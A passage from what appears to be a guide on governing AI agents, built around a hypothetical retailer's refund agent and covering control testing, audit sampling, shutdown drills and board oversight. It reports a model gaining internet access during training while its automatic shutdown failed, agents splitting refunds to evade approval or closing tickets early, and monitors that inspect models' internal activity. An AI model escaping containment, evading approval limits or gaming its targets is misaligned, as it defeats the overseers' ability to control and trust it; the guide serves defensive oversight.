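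But the draft would not count as a control in the retailer's matrix. It covers only MAI models, not other models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so it may not apply to the refund agent. It also only describes intended behaviour and would not block a payment. There is no evidence yet that it works, because Microsoft is not using the draft to train its models. The company planned to have a revised version towards the end of 2026, which would guide model development from 2027.

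Hennis therefore recommends treating the code as evidence and not as a control. A retailer that uses an MAI model could test whether the model ignores instructions in a customer's email, and complain to Microsoft if it doesn't. The retailer would still have to set its own monetary limits, since a code for all of Microsoft's customers can't include one retailer's $200 threshold.

### Ready-made controls from NIST

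A company that finds many gaps may prefer to adopt a published set of controls instead of designing each one itself. The American standards agency NIST is working on such sets, which it calls overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with extra guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. These overlays take their controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls.

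NIST's control overlays for AI agents aren't ready. In early December 2026, the project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed "single agent" and "multi-agent" systems only as proposed use cases. NIST released the project's concept paper in August 2025. The only draft overlay listed is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates which customers will leave. In October, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, as a recent executive order requires, without adding any controls.

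Even the finished overlays will probably leave gaps in the retailer's matrix, because they focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That focus should help against instructions in a customer's email, but perhaps not against an agent that uses its normal permissions to close tickets early.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Two of the practices could suggest new columns for the matrix, one for checking and securing the monitors themselves and one for strengthening containment before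 restarting an agent after an incident.

However, the retailer shouldn't use the document's definition of an incident to decide which risks to include. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action directed by an attacker doesn't count as uninstructed. So an agent that split a refund to avoid approval could meet the definition if the action were significant enough, but an agent that followed instructions in a fraudster's email would not.

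### Decisions for the refund agent

The retailer can now score each risk and choose a response. The harm ratings are invented judgements, and another retailer might reasonably change them.

| Risk | Coverage today | Possible harm | Response | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in a customer's email | Partly | High: nobody can take back disclosed data | Let the agent open only the order under discussion and reply only to the address on it | False claims below $200 |
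| Model update | Partly | High: $240,000 in 30 days | Check approval rates every day | About $8,000 if the check works on the first day |
| Closed tickets | Uncovered | Medium: customers don't get money they are owed | Require the customer's confirmation before a ticket closes | The agent may press customers to confirm |
| Split refunds | Partly | Medium: large refunds go out without approval | Require approval once refunds on an order pass $200 | False claims spread over several orders |
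| Second agent | Partly | Low: one extra refund at a time | Refuse a second refund for the same item | Duplicates through another system, such as gift cards |

The only uncovered risk is third on the list because the order of work should depend not only on how much protection the retailer has, but also on how much harm is possible and whether anyone can reverse it.

The daily check has a good chance of catching the faulty update. If the agent wrongly pays an extra 5% of requests, its approval rate rises by five percentage points, while chance usually moves the daily rate by no more than about two. The check would be less likely to catch a fault that affected only 1% of requests. Such a fault would cost $1,600 a day and take 150 days to reach $240,000, so the retailer should keep the monthly audit as well.

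Each new control also needs its own column and the same five questions. The limits on split refunds and duplicates and the existing approval above $200 all depend on the payment system. If the retailer gives the agent a gift card tool that pays customers through a different system, all three could fail at once.

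## Testing whether the controls work

The retailer has chosen its new controls but has not yet tested them. It may have to devise some of the tests itself. Lee and colleagues found that the IBM developers they interviewed lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls were effective. Nine of the 35 had put off work on risks because of time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate new safeguards.

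### From paper to live use

The cheapest way to test a control is on paper first, then in a test environment, and finally in live use. For example, the rule that requires approval once refunds on an order total more than $200 can be tested in this order.

The team takes one event, such as the $350 refund that the agent splits in two, and follows it through the control step by step on paper. The payment system should pay the first $175, then add the second request to the first and hold the second payment for an employee. At each step, the team asks where the system gets its information. The team might discover that the system counts only completed refunds, and that a refund takes an hour to complete. A second request within that hour would then go through. The team can find this design flaw without running any software.

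Next, the team sends the same two requests to a copy of the payment system to find where the software differs from the description. For example, IT may have switched on the rule for website orders but forgotten telephone orders.

In live use, the payment system's log shows how many refunds the rule has held and what employees did with them. If the rule has held no refunds in three months, the agent may never have split one, or somebody may have switched the rule off. A harmless test order will show whether the rule is still on.

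IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. The retailer could start with 100 refunds a day, which would reduce the damage if a control passed the first two stages but failed in practice.

The business owner should write down the pass mark before the test, since a failure is easy to explain away afterwards. Internal audit should then repeat some of the tests with its own cases, because the people who designed a control tend to test it against the events they designed it for.

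### Procedures for four controls

A false pass is a result that looks like success although the control would fail when needed. Each type of control has a common one:

| Control | Procedure | Pass mark | Common false pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission limits | Use the agent's own credentials to request each forbidden action in a test environment | The system refuses and logs every request | The agent declines to try, so nothing tests the limit |
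| Human approval | Mix wrong requests with real ones and record each decision | Reviewers reject at least nine in ten wrong requests and few honest ones | Reviewers know which day the test is |
| Monitoring alarms | Add a known fault to a copy of a normal day's records | The right person receives the alarm and acts within the accepted time | The alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Shutdown | Give the stop order while the agent is busy | No action takes place after the agreed number of seconds | The screen shows "stopped" while queued payments continue |

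The pass marks are examples, and the right figure depends on the loss the board would accept. One of the IBM developers set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent, because below that level the agent would be "actively harming your system". If the refund agent got only 80% of its decisions right, it would make 400 wrong decisions a day.

A permission limit fails the test if it lets through even one forbidden payment. A fixed rule normally produces the same result for the same request, so repeating a request hundreds of times adds little. The team learns more by varying the request, trying at least one forbidden action for each tool and amounts just below, at and just above each limit. The team should repeat all of these tests whenever IT changes the payment system.

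An alarm needs a more careful pass mark because chance affects whether it sounds. Suppose the daily check on approval rates raises an alarm when the rate is more than two percentage points above the usual 65%. It will almost always catch the faulty model update, but each day it will have only about a one-in-six chance of catching a fault that adds just 20 wrong approvals a day. With no fault, it will still raise an alarm about once a month.

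The retailer could lower the threshold to catch smaller faults, but it would get more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them. The register should therefore state which faults the alarm isn't expected to catch quickly.

### What a monthly sample can find

The monthly audit is the retailer's main check on small refunds that have already gone out. The agent handles about 60,000 refunds a month. If 0.5% of them are wrong, there are 300 errors, worth $24,000 at an average of $80. Suppose the auditor draws 60 refunds at random:

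Chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ = 26%

In about three months out of four, the sample will contain no errors, and the audit report will probably say that the auditor found no exceptions. A larger sample helps, but it takes much longer to check at three minutes a refund:

| Refunds in the sample | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of at least one | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
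| 60 | 0.3 | 26% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1.5 | 78% | 15 hours |
| 600 | 3 | 95% | 30 hours |

These chances assume that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, because a false claim often looks like a true one, her chance of finding an error in a sample of 60 falls to 14%.

A sample of 60 is better at finding a large fault. If a model update makes the agent wrongly pay 5% of requests for a whole month, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one of those payments. If the update arrives two days before the month ends, the chance is 18%.

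One error in a sample of 60 doesn't measure the error rate very well either. The sample rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. The auditor should treat the error as a reason to look further, starting with similar refunds.

She can improve her chances by drawing more refunds from suspicious groups, such as those just under $200 or those that follow a rejection. But the error rate in such a sample will probably be higher than in refunds generally, so she shouldn't apply it to all 60,000. A small random sample is also worth keeping, because the agent may be making mistakes nobody suspects.

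### Checking every refund

The alternative to sampling is a program that compares every refund with other records. Suppose it detects 60% of wrong refunds, but also wrongly flags 1% of correct ones for an employee to check:

| | Random sample of 600 | Automated check of all 60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refunds found | About 3 | 180 |
| Value of those refunds | About $240 | $14,400 |
| Correct refunds that an employee checks | About 597 | 597 |
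| Employee time | 30 hours | 39 hours |
| Wrong refunds still undetected | About 297 | 120 |

The automated check takes nine more hours of work but finds about 60 times as many errors. It can also run before the money leaves, which would turn a detective control into a preventive one. However, more than three in four of its alerts are false, and employees need to know this or they may conclude the program is broken.

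The advantage depends on the 60% figure, which is invented. A program can find only errors that contradict some record, and a made-up story about a broken kettle may not contradict any. The retailer should therefore keep an audit sample, but draw it from refunds that the program has passed. With 120 errors left among those refunds, a sample of 600 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one.

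The program can also stop working without anyone noticing, because people may assume that a day with no alerts had no wrong refunds. One remedy is to give it a known wrong refund every morning, on a test order that can't pay out, and alert an employee if the program fails to flag it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 300 refund requests and the agent makes no mistakes. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent never makes any. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer can find the rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

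(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
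| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 a month |

The 300 clean trials are encouraging, and the true rate may be much lower than the bound. But the trials can't rule out 20 wrong refunds a day. To rule out more than one a month, the retailer would need as many trials as there are live requests in three months. For very rare failures, a technical limit on the damage is usually more practical than further testing.

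If the agent fails once, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the team fixes the fault, it has to start the count again rather than remove the failed case and report 299 clean trials. Those trials tested the agent before the fix, which may have changed how it handles other requests.

Repeating the same cases doesn't produce many independent trials either. If the team runs 300 requests ten times each, it has 3,000 results but only 300 different situations. The repeats show whether the agent handles those requests consistently, but they are little help in predicting how it will handle new ones.

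### Where the inference breaks down

The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble the tests and that the agent will stay the same. Three things commonly break these assumptions.

After a model update, the old trials are at best a rough guide to how the agent will behave, which is one reason APRA criticises point-in-time assurance. The retailer can't wait for 3,000 new trials after every small change, but it can run fewer before the new version handles its first small share of requests.

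**Deliberate attackers.** An attacker looks for weaknesses that honest customers would only come across by chance, and then uses them repeatedly. Suppose one request in 10,000 is worded in a way that makes the agent pay a false claim. The agent would probably pass 3,000 random tests, and honest customers would trigger the fault about once every five days. A fraudster who found the wording could send it 100 times in a day and collect up to $20,000. Random trials can't put an upper bound on this loss, however many the retailer runs, so it should hire people to attack the agent in a test environment and also cap the amount a successful attacker could take.

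**Unrepresentative tests.** Suppose 5% of live requests are long disputes, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong. That is ten wrong decisions a day, but a test of only short, clear complaints would reveal none of them. A test with the right mix can also mislead, because 300 requests would include only about 15 disputes. Even if the agent handled all 15 correctly, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% on disputes. The retailer needs a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each type of request that could do serious harm.

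Tests can miss important failures before deployment, even at a leading AI developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

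The requests that the refund agent has already handled are probably the best source of realistic tests. The team can remove details that identify customers, then replay these requests, including long disputes and cases where something went wrong, on a copy of the agent.

### Whether people review what they approve

Human approval is harder to test than a permission limit because an employee can make the right choice without thinking about it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have found it among pilots and doctors, including experienced ones. IMDA considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable, presumably because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has little reason to expect a bad one.

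In experiments where people search images for a target, they miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. A more accurate agent may therefore also make its reviewers less effective, because its errors are rarer. The experiments did not involve refunds, and the size of the effect will depend on the workload and on how the screen presents each case. The retailer should therefore measure what share of errors its own reviewers miss.

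IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly, and to monitor override rates and response times. The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. Reviewing 40 refunds a day should take about two hours. If the log shows that a reviewer approved all 40 in six minutes, she spent an average of nine seconds on each and can't have looked at many photographs. A long response time is weaker evidence of careful review, since she may have left the case open while doing something else.

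A reviewer who rarely overrides the agent may still be checking its proposals carefully. If 98% of the proposals are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them, and one who never reads anything will approve 100%. At 40 refunds a day, the difference is less than one rejection a day. To tell the two reviewers apart, the retailer needs to give them cases whose right answer it already knows.

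The retailer can test its reviewers by planting errors, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. Somebody outside the review team would write false claims that look like ordinary cases and place them in the approval queue. The payment system must recognise these claims and refuse to pay them even if a reviewer approves them. The retailer should tell reviewers that planted claims exist, but not when to expect them.

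Here are some invented results for three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Typical time | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 98% | 3 minutes | 9 of 10 | She reads the cases, and most of them are fine |
| Ben | 99% | 9 seconds | 2 of 10 | He approves almost everything without reading it |
| Chloe | 70% | 2 minutes | 10 of 10 | She probably rejects many honest claims |

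Approval rates alone would make Ana and Ben look almost the same. Chloe has the best score on planted errors, but the retailer should check a sample of her rejections before it praises her. If managers punish people for missing planted errors, more reviewers will behave like Chloe.

Ten planted errors are enough to identify Ben's problem but not to measure Ana's skill precisely. Even if a reviewer caught 30 out of 30, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%, by the rule of three. Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers alert, but their performance could fall if the retailer stopped.

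The planted cases should include some in which no single request looks wrong. OpenAI warns that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. For example, a customer might claim for the same broken kettle on three different orders. A reviewer who sees only one order can't detect this, however carefully she works. If every reviewer misses such cases, the retailer should change what the approval screen shows.

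### Automated checkers with the same weaknesses

Having an AI model check the agent's work is cheaper than having a person do it, and people get bored. But this check, like any second control, adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first control, so the team has to test the two together.

Suppose the team has 200 claims that it knows to be false. The agent wrongly pays 20 of them. The checker, tested separately on all 200, also accepts 20. If the failures were independent, only about two false claims would get past both. But when the team compares the results, it finds that the checker accepts 12 of the 20 that the agent pays:

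| | False claims that get through | Share of all 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 20 | 10% |
| Agent and checker, if independent | 2 | 1% |
| Agent and checker, as tested | 12 | 6% |

The checker's advertised accuracy of 90% is correct, but the team needs it to work on the agent's own mistakes, where its accuracy is 40%. The team should therefore collect those mistakes and test every proposed checker on them. If the team then adjusts the checker until it catches all 20, fresh cases will be needed to find out whether the improvement is real.

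A check's value also depends on what the checker reads. One of the IBM developers built a validation agent that checked whether another agent's explanation matched its recommended steps. That can catch muddled work, but a well-explained refund for an invented broken kettle would pass. The agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for evidence either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that a model's reasoning text does not always reflect its motives or goals.

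Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitors include classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text. These pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool actions, the full sequence of events and any available reasoning. A retailer that buys its agent from a supplier usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can give its checker the payment log, the courier's record and the customer's earlier claims. If the checker doesn't also read the customer's email, a false story in that email can't mislead it.

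### The stop that took two and a half hours

An incident at OpenAI shows why a company should test its alarm and its shutdown together. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access during training, though it should have had none. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

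Almost nine-tenths of that time passed after a person had acknowledged the alert. A test that ended when someone acknowledged the alert would have given the system an excellent score.

Under the company's procedures for such situations, which Fortune reported in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of detection. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. It is unclear whether these procedures covered the September run, but the alert came well within the first limit and the shutdown took far longer than the second allows.

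OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety documents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops. A company may therefore need a shutdown more than once.

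In November, OpenAI described a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* explains that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The output also stops if the central system fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, places this measure among the company's wider safeguards. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop takes effect in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

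The delay remains because the system stores the result of its check on whether a model has permission to run, and the model can continue until that result expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The retailer could have the same problem if its payment system stores an agent's permissions for an hour.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, so they don't include the time spent noticing a problem or arguing about it. At the refund agent's average rate, a 35-second delay would allow about one more refund. The September delay, from the first harmful action to the manual stop, would allow about 230, worth nearly $19,000. The retailer also can't rely on OpenAI's Control Room to stop the refund agent, even if the agent uses an OpenAI model, because Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure and not its customers' applications.

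OpenAI's policy on failed safeguards is easier to copy. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company investigates them whether or not they cause harm. If the refund agent's alarm fails on a day with no wrong refunds, the retailer should still record a failed control and find out why it failed.

### A shutdown drill

The retailer should run its first shutdown drill in a test environment, then repeat it with the live agent at a quiet time when clerks are ready to take over. Whoever would be on duty on a Sunday evening should give the shutdown order, using only the written instructions, because a drill in which the engineer who built the stop button presses it wouldn't show whether anyone else can use it.

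Someone records the exact time of the stop order, then counts every later payment, email and ticket change. The count must come from the systems that carried out those actions, because an agent that has stopped writing to its own log may still have payments in a queue. The test version should also run at full speed, because a faulty agent could issue refunds much faster than customers send requests, which is one every 43 seconds on average.

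After the agent is stopped, a member of the IT team tests each of its keys with a harmless request. Every request should fail. If one succeeds, the retailer has stopped the agent, but any other program that has that key can still use the agent's access.

**The drill should include subordinate agents.** The refund agent may have created helpers to examine photographs or check deliveries, and some may have their own access. The team should start the drill while several helpers are working, then confirm that each one has stopped. It should also confirm that scheduled jobs have stopped, since one set for midnight could restart the agent after everyone has gone home.

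The retailer should test its manual fallback by having clerks process real requests by hand for at least a few hours. If it has kept ten clerks and each handles 40 refunds a day, they can process 400 of the 2,000 daily requests. The queue then grows by 1,600 a day, to 4,800 after three days. The retailer may be able to tolerate that if the clerks can pick out urgent cases, but managers should know the figure before an emergency.

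APRA requires credible fallback processes where AI supports a financial firm's critical operations. People's skills can fade while an agent does the work, and IMDA notes that this can affect business continuity. A clerk who hasn't assessed a damage claim for a year may no longer manage the old figure of 40 a day, and a drill will show this.

Suppose the first drill produces these results:

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
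| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the agent stops planning new actions | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | Pass |
| Refunds after the first 60 seconds | 0 | 14, from a queue | Fail: the stop must also freeze the queue |
| Credentials that still work | 0 | 1, used by a photograph helper | Fail: revoke helpers' keys with the agent's |
| Requests that ten clerks handle in half a day | 200 | 130 | Fail: retrain the clerks or keep more of them |

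At $80 each, the 14 refunds would cost at most $1,120, so the loss is small. The queue would be much more serious if a faulty agent had filled it with thousands of payments before anyone gave the order.

Restarting the agent also needs a test. When the retailer switches it back on, the agent may find a half-finished case, miss that a payment has already gone out, and pay again. Before the restart, an employee should compare unfinished cases with the payment log. The team should also confirm that the original fault is gone, or they will soon have to stop the agent again.

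## How a board can judge whether controls are sufficient

In its first shutdown drill, the retailer found that the refund agent stops planning within 20 seconds, but that queued refunds can still go out afterwards. The decision to keep the agent running while IT fixes this depends on how much risk the board will accept. Controls are sufficient when the residual risk is within the appetite the board has set and current evidence supports that claim.

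Suppose management reports that wrong refunds cost about $8,000 a month, and the board's limit is $10,000. If the $8,000 figure dates from before the provider replaced the agent's model, it comes from a different agent, and the board doesn't know whether the controls are sufficient.

Controls can be sufficient and still allow some losses. If the limit on losses is $10,000 a month, 100 wrong refunds of $80 would be acceptable, because they total $8,000. A month without losses is weak evidence that controls are sufficient, because a broken stop button causes no losses until somebody needs to use it.

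### Stating the appetite in numbers

A board might say it has "a low appetite for customer harm". When employees issue refunds, their managers can work out what this means in each case. Nobody makes that judgement before an AI agent issues each refund, so the board needs limits that software can enforce or a test can check.

AICD and Human Technology Institute's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) comes from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and a university research centre. It suggests that a board may want different appetites for generative and agentic AI, or for systems that face staff and customers. It also lists a documented appetite for the tasks an agent may perform as a common control. For the refund agent, the board might set these limits:

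| Limit | Why the board needs it |
| --- | --- |
| One fault may cost no more than $40,000 before containment | It determines how fast the controls must work |
| Routine wrong refunds may cost no more than $10,000 a month | Small, steady errors may never set off an alarm |
| The agent may never refund more than $200 on an order without an employee's approval | The payment system can enforce it |
| One failure may expose no more than one customer's data | IT can check what the agent is able to open |
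| No refund may go out more than 60 seconds after a stop order | A drill can test it |

Some faults would reach the $40,000 limit much faster than others. The retailer has five days to contain the faulty model update, but a fault that made the agent pay $200 on all 2,000 daily requests would reach the limit in 2.4 hours. The board should therefore ask which faults management considered when it said the agent was within the limit.

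A limit on how many customers one failure could expose is easier to verify than a statement that the board has no appetite for disclosing customers' data, though directors may prefer the latter. No number of tests can show that a failure rate is zero, so managers would either never meet a limit of zero or learn to ignore it.

### What APRA and recent surveys found about boards

APRA observed that boards were strongly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI risks. It also noted an "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries", with too little examination of unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. This is a serious weakness because vendors choose which cases to demonstrate and have little reason to show one that fails.

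APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and challenge management. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring that covers suppliers and clearly defined triggers for action when AI does not work as expected. A trigger lets the board decide what to do before anyone is under pressure. For example, the retailer's board could decide now that the agent must stop if any fault has cost $20,000. APRA warns that it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

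Many directors say their boards need stronger AI skills. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of US public companies. Directors could choose up to three skills that "your board as a whole" needs to strengthen for more effective oversight, and 71% of the 594 who answered chose AI. A competent board may also want to improve, so this doesn't mean that 71% of boards are failing. But only 27% of directors called specialised expertise, such as AI or cyber security, very important in choosing the next board member, compared with 81% for fitting the board's culture. PwC sells advice to companies on these subjects.

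A survey for IBM, which sells AI systems and software to govern them, suggests that many boards also lack figures. Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September at employers with at least 1,000 staff, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Without such a figure, a board can hardly judge whether that risk is within its appetite.

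The survey's main finding is that four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Incidents included agent failures, data exposure, wrong AI-driven decisions and security breaches. Of the organisations affected, 40% changed an AI policy or framework in response. These figures are hard to interpret. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that they come from executives' reports, not an independent audit. An incident that reaches senior leaders may also show that staff report problems properly, and some incidents call for a repair rather than a new policy.

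Naming somebody as responsible doesn't give that person control. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April (IBM, 2026). Two-thirds had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*.

### Seven questions for management

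A board can start with the question from Evans and colleagues about risks outside existing controls, but management can answer it in general terms. Directors can check the answers more easily if they ask more specific questions. The examples below are invented.

| Question | An answer that should satisfy the board | An answer that should not | What to request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which agents did the last search find that were not on our list? | "Four. We retired three and gave the other an owner." | "None. Staff must register every agent." | The search results and the sources behind them |
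| Which risks have no control that fully covers them? | A list with the largest expected loss, who accepted each risk and until when | "Every risk in the register has a control." | The matrix of risks and controls, with the reasons for two ratings that a director picks |
| Which control last failed a test? | "The shutdown. Refunds left a queue, and we repeat the drill next week." | "Everything passed." | The report of the failed test and the retest |
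| How long would a fault last, and what would it cost? | A measured time and a loss for several sizes of fault | "We monitor the agent in real time." | A timed test with a planted fault |
| What has changed since we approved the agent? | A dated list that covers the model, tools, permissions and data, with test results | "We haven't changed anything." | The agent's card at approval and today |
| What happens if the supplier changes or withdraws the model? | A notice period, a tested fallback and a right to audit | "The supplier is a market leader." | The contract terms and the last fallback test |
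| Who may stop the agent tonight without asking anyone? | The name of the person on duty, who has done it in a drill | "The executive team would meet." | A demonstration by that person on a test copy |

The question about a failed test may be the most revealing. If no control has ever failed a test, the tests are probably too easy or someone is keeping the failures from the board. Managers will stop reporting failures if directors punish them for it, so the board should look mainly at how quickly the team found and fixed each failure.

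"We haven't changed anything" may be true and still leave out changes that the provider or a courier has made.

Supplier dependence deserves persistent questioning from the board. In the Censuswide survey, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in their governance of suppliers' and partners' AI, and only 21% continuously monitored third-party AI risk. AICD and the Human Technology Institute advise boards to find out what tests the organisation ran before it adopted a supplier's product, who owns the supplier and which other providers the supplier depends on.

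A live demonstration is harder to polish than a slide. At the Australian bank Westpac, according to a case study in the same guide, developers and product owners demonstrate AI live to the executive team, though these sessions are meant to build knowledge, not to review risk. When a board asks to see a control demonstrated, a director should choose the test case, because management may otherwise show only one that it knows will work.

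Directors can't verify every answer themselves. If internal audit checked two of the seven each quarter, it would cover them all within a year.

### How three sources of advice compare

The AICD and Human Technology Institute guide is the broadest of the three, because it also covers strategy, staff and financial returns. Its red flags for boards include agentic systems adopted without rigorous risk identification and controls. But some of its questions are easy to answer inadequately. Management could answer "What controls are in place to manage agentic risks?" with a long list of controls and no evidence that any of them works.

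The Governance Institute of Australia is more specific about agents. It wants boards and executives to approve a statement of authority for each agent, setting out which decisions it may make, its financial limits, when it must escalate and which matters are reserved for people. It also wants boards to oversee the sampling of live decisions. The institute's sponsors, which include a governance software company and an AI ethics consultancy, contributed to its paper, but the institute acknowledges there that ways of governing agents "remain relatively untested".

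Independent records such as the payment log are better evidence than an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), although the paper advises companies to prioritise the chain of thought when they design records for audit.

The World Economic Forum published the most forceful advice, although it states that the views are the writer's own. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, proposes three immediate exercises for boards:

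- A "shadow agent audit" looks for informal automation that staff have built.
- A liability stress-test checks whether directors and officers insurance, which covers claims against directors personally, extends to harm by autonomous AI.
- In a "synthetic subpoena" drill, management defends one high-stakes decision by an agent as if a court had demanded an explanation.

A director could run the last of these on the refund agent by picking a $190 payment for a broken microwave. Management would have to produce the customer's email, the order record, the model version, the agent's tool calls and the rule that allowed the payment. This is a good test of the records, but one decision is little evidence about the other 2,000 that day, and a well-documented payment may still be wrong.

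Under Sharma's stopping rule, a system should not be operating if leaders can't trace such a decision to defined objectives and human intent. That strict standard seems right for refusing somebody a loan, but for an $80 refund, the retailer could reasonably rely on a measured error rate instead.

The support for all this advice is uneven:

| Advice | Who gives it | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
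| Search for unlisted agents | All three | Surveys in which most organisations had found unknown agents, although vendors paid for many of them |
| Examine what the agent's targets reward | Sharma | A simulation in which a service agent learned to give refunds for high ratings |
| Check that human review is more than a formality | Governance Institute of Australia | Experiments on automation bias in other kinds of work |
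| Obtain independent assurance | AICD and Human Technology Institute; Governance Institute of Australia | APRA's finding that many internal audit teams lacked the skills |
| Write a statement of authority for each agent | Governance Institute of Australia | Judgement, although nobody can spot an unauthorised action without knowing what is authorised |
| Check directors' insurance | Sharma | Judgement; Sharma gives no figures for the claim that most boards are probably underinsured |
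| Hold a synthetic subpoena drill | Sharma | Judgement; Sharma reports no trials |

Most of the evidence shows that a problem exists, and little of it shows that the recommended remedy solves it. The retailer can still try the untested ideas that take little effort. For instance, it can ask an insurance broker about AI agents in one email, though insurance only reimburses a loss and does not contain it.

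Evans and colleagues also recommend testing the shutdown of agents like any other business continuity measure, and this advice is better supported. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which shows why such testing is needed.

### What the law expects of directors

In Australia, section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors to act with reasonable care and diligence. The corporate regulator, ASIC, interprets this general duty as extending to the adoption and use of AI. It says directors should be aware of their company's use of AI, their own reliance on AI-generated information and the reasonably foreseeable risks. Evans and colleagues go a little further and write that directors' duties "apply squarely" to agentic AI. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle how much oversight is enough.

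The closest decision that the Governance Institute of Australia discusses is *ASIC v RI Advice*, in which the Federal Court found that a financial services company had breached its licence obligations because its cyber security measures were inadequate. The company had admitted the facts, and the finding concerned its duties as a licence holder, not those of its directors. The institute's paper predicts that ASIC will take a similar view of AI risks, though no court has to agree.

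Directors should also be careful about how they read reports on agents. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Justice Michael Lee saw nothing inherently objectionable in directors using AI to help with board papers, but he warned against letting it become an excuse for undisciplined information or a private habit not governed by an agreed policy. His remarks concern directors' own use of AI and do not set a standard for supervising agents.

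Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, imposes a separate duty of oversight on directors. The duty began with the *Caremark* decision in 1996, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed the test for breaching it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak, the court let a shareholder proceed with a claim against an ice cream maker's directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

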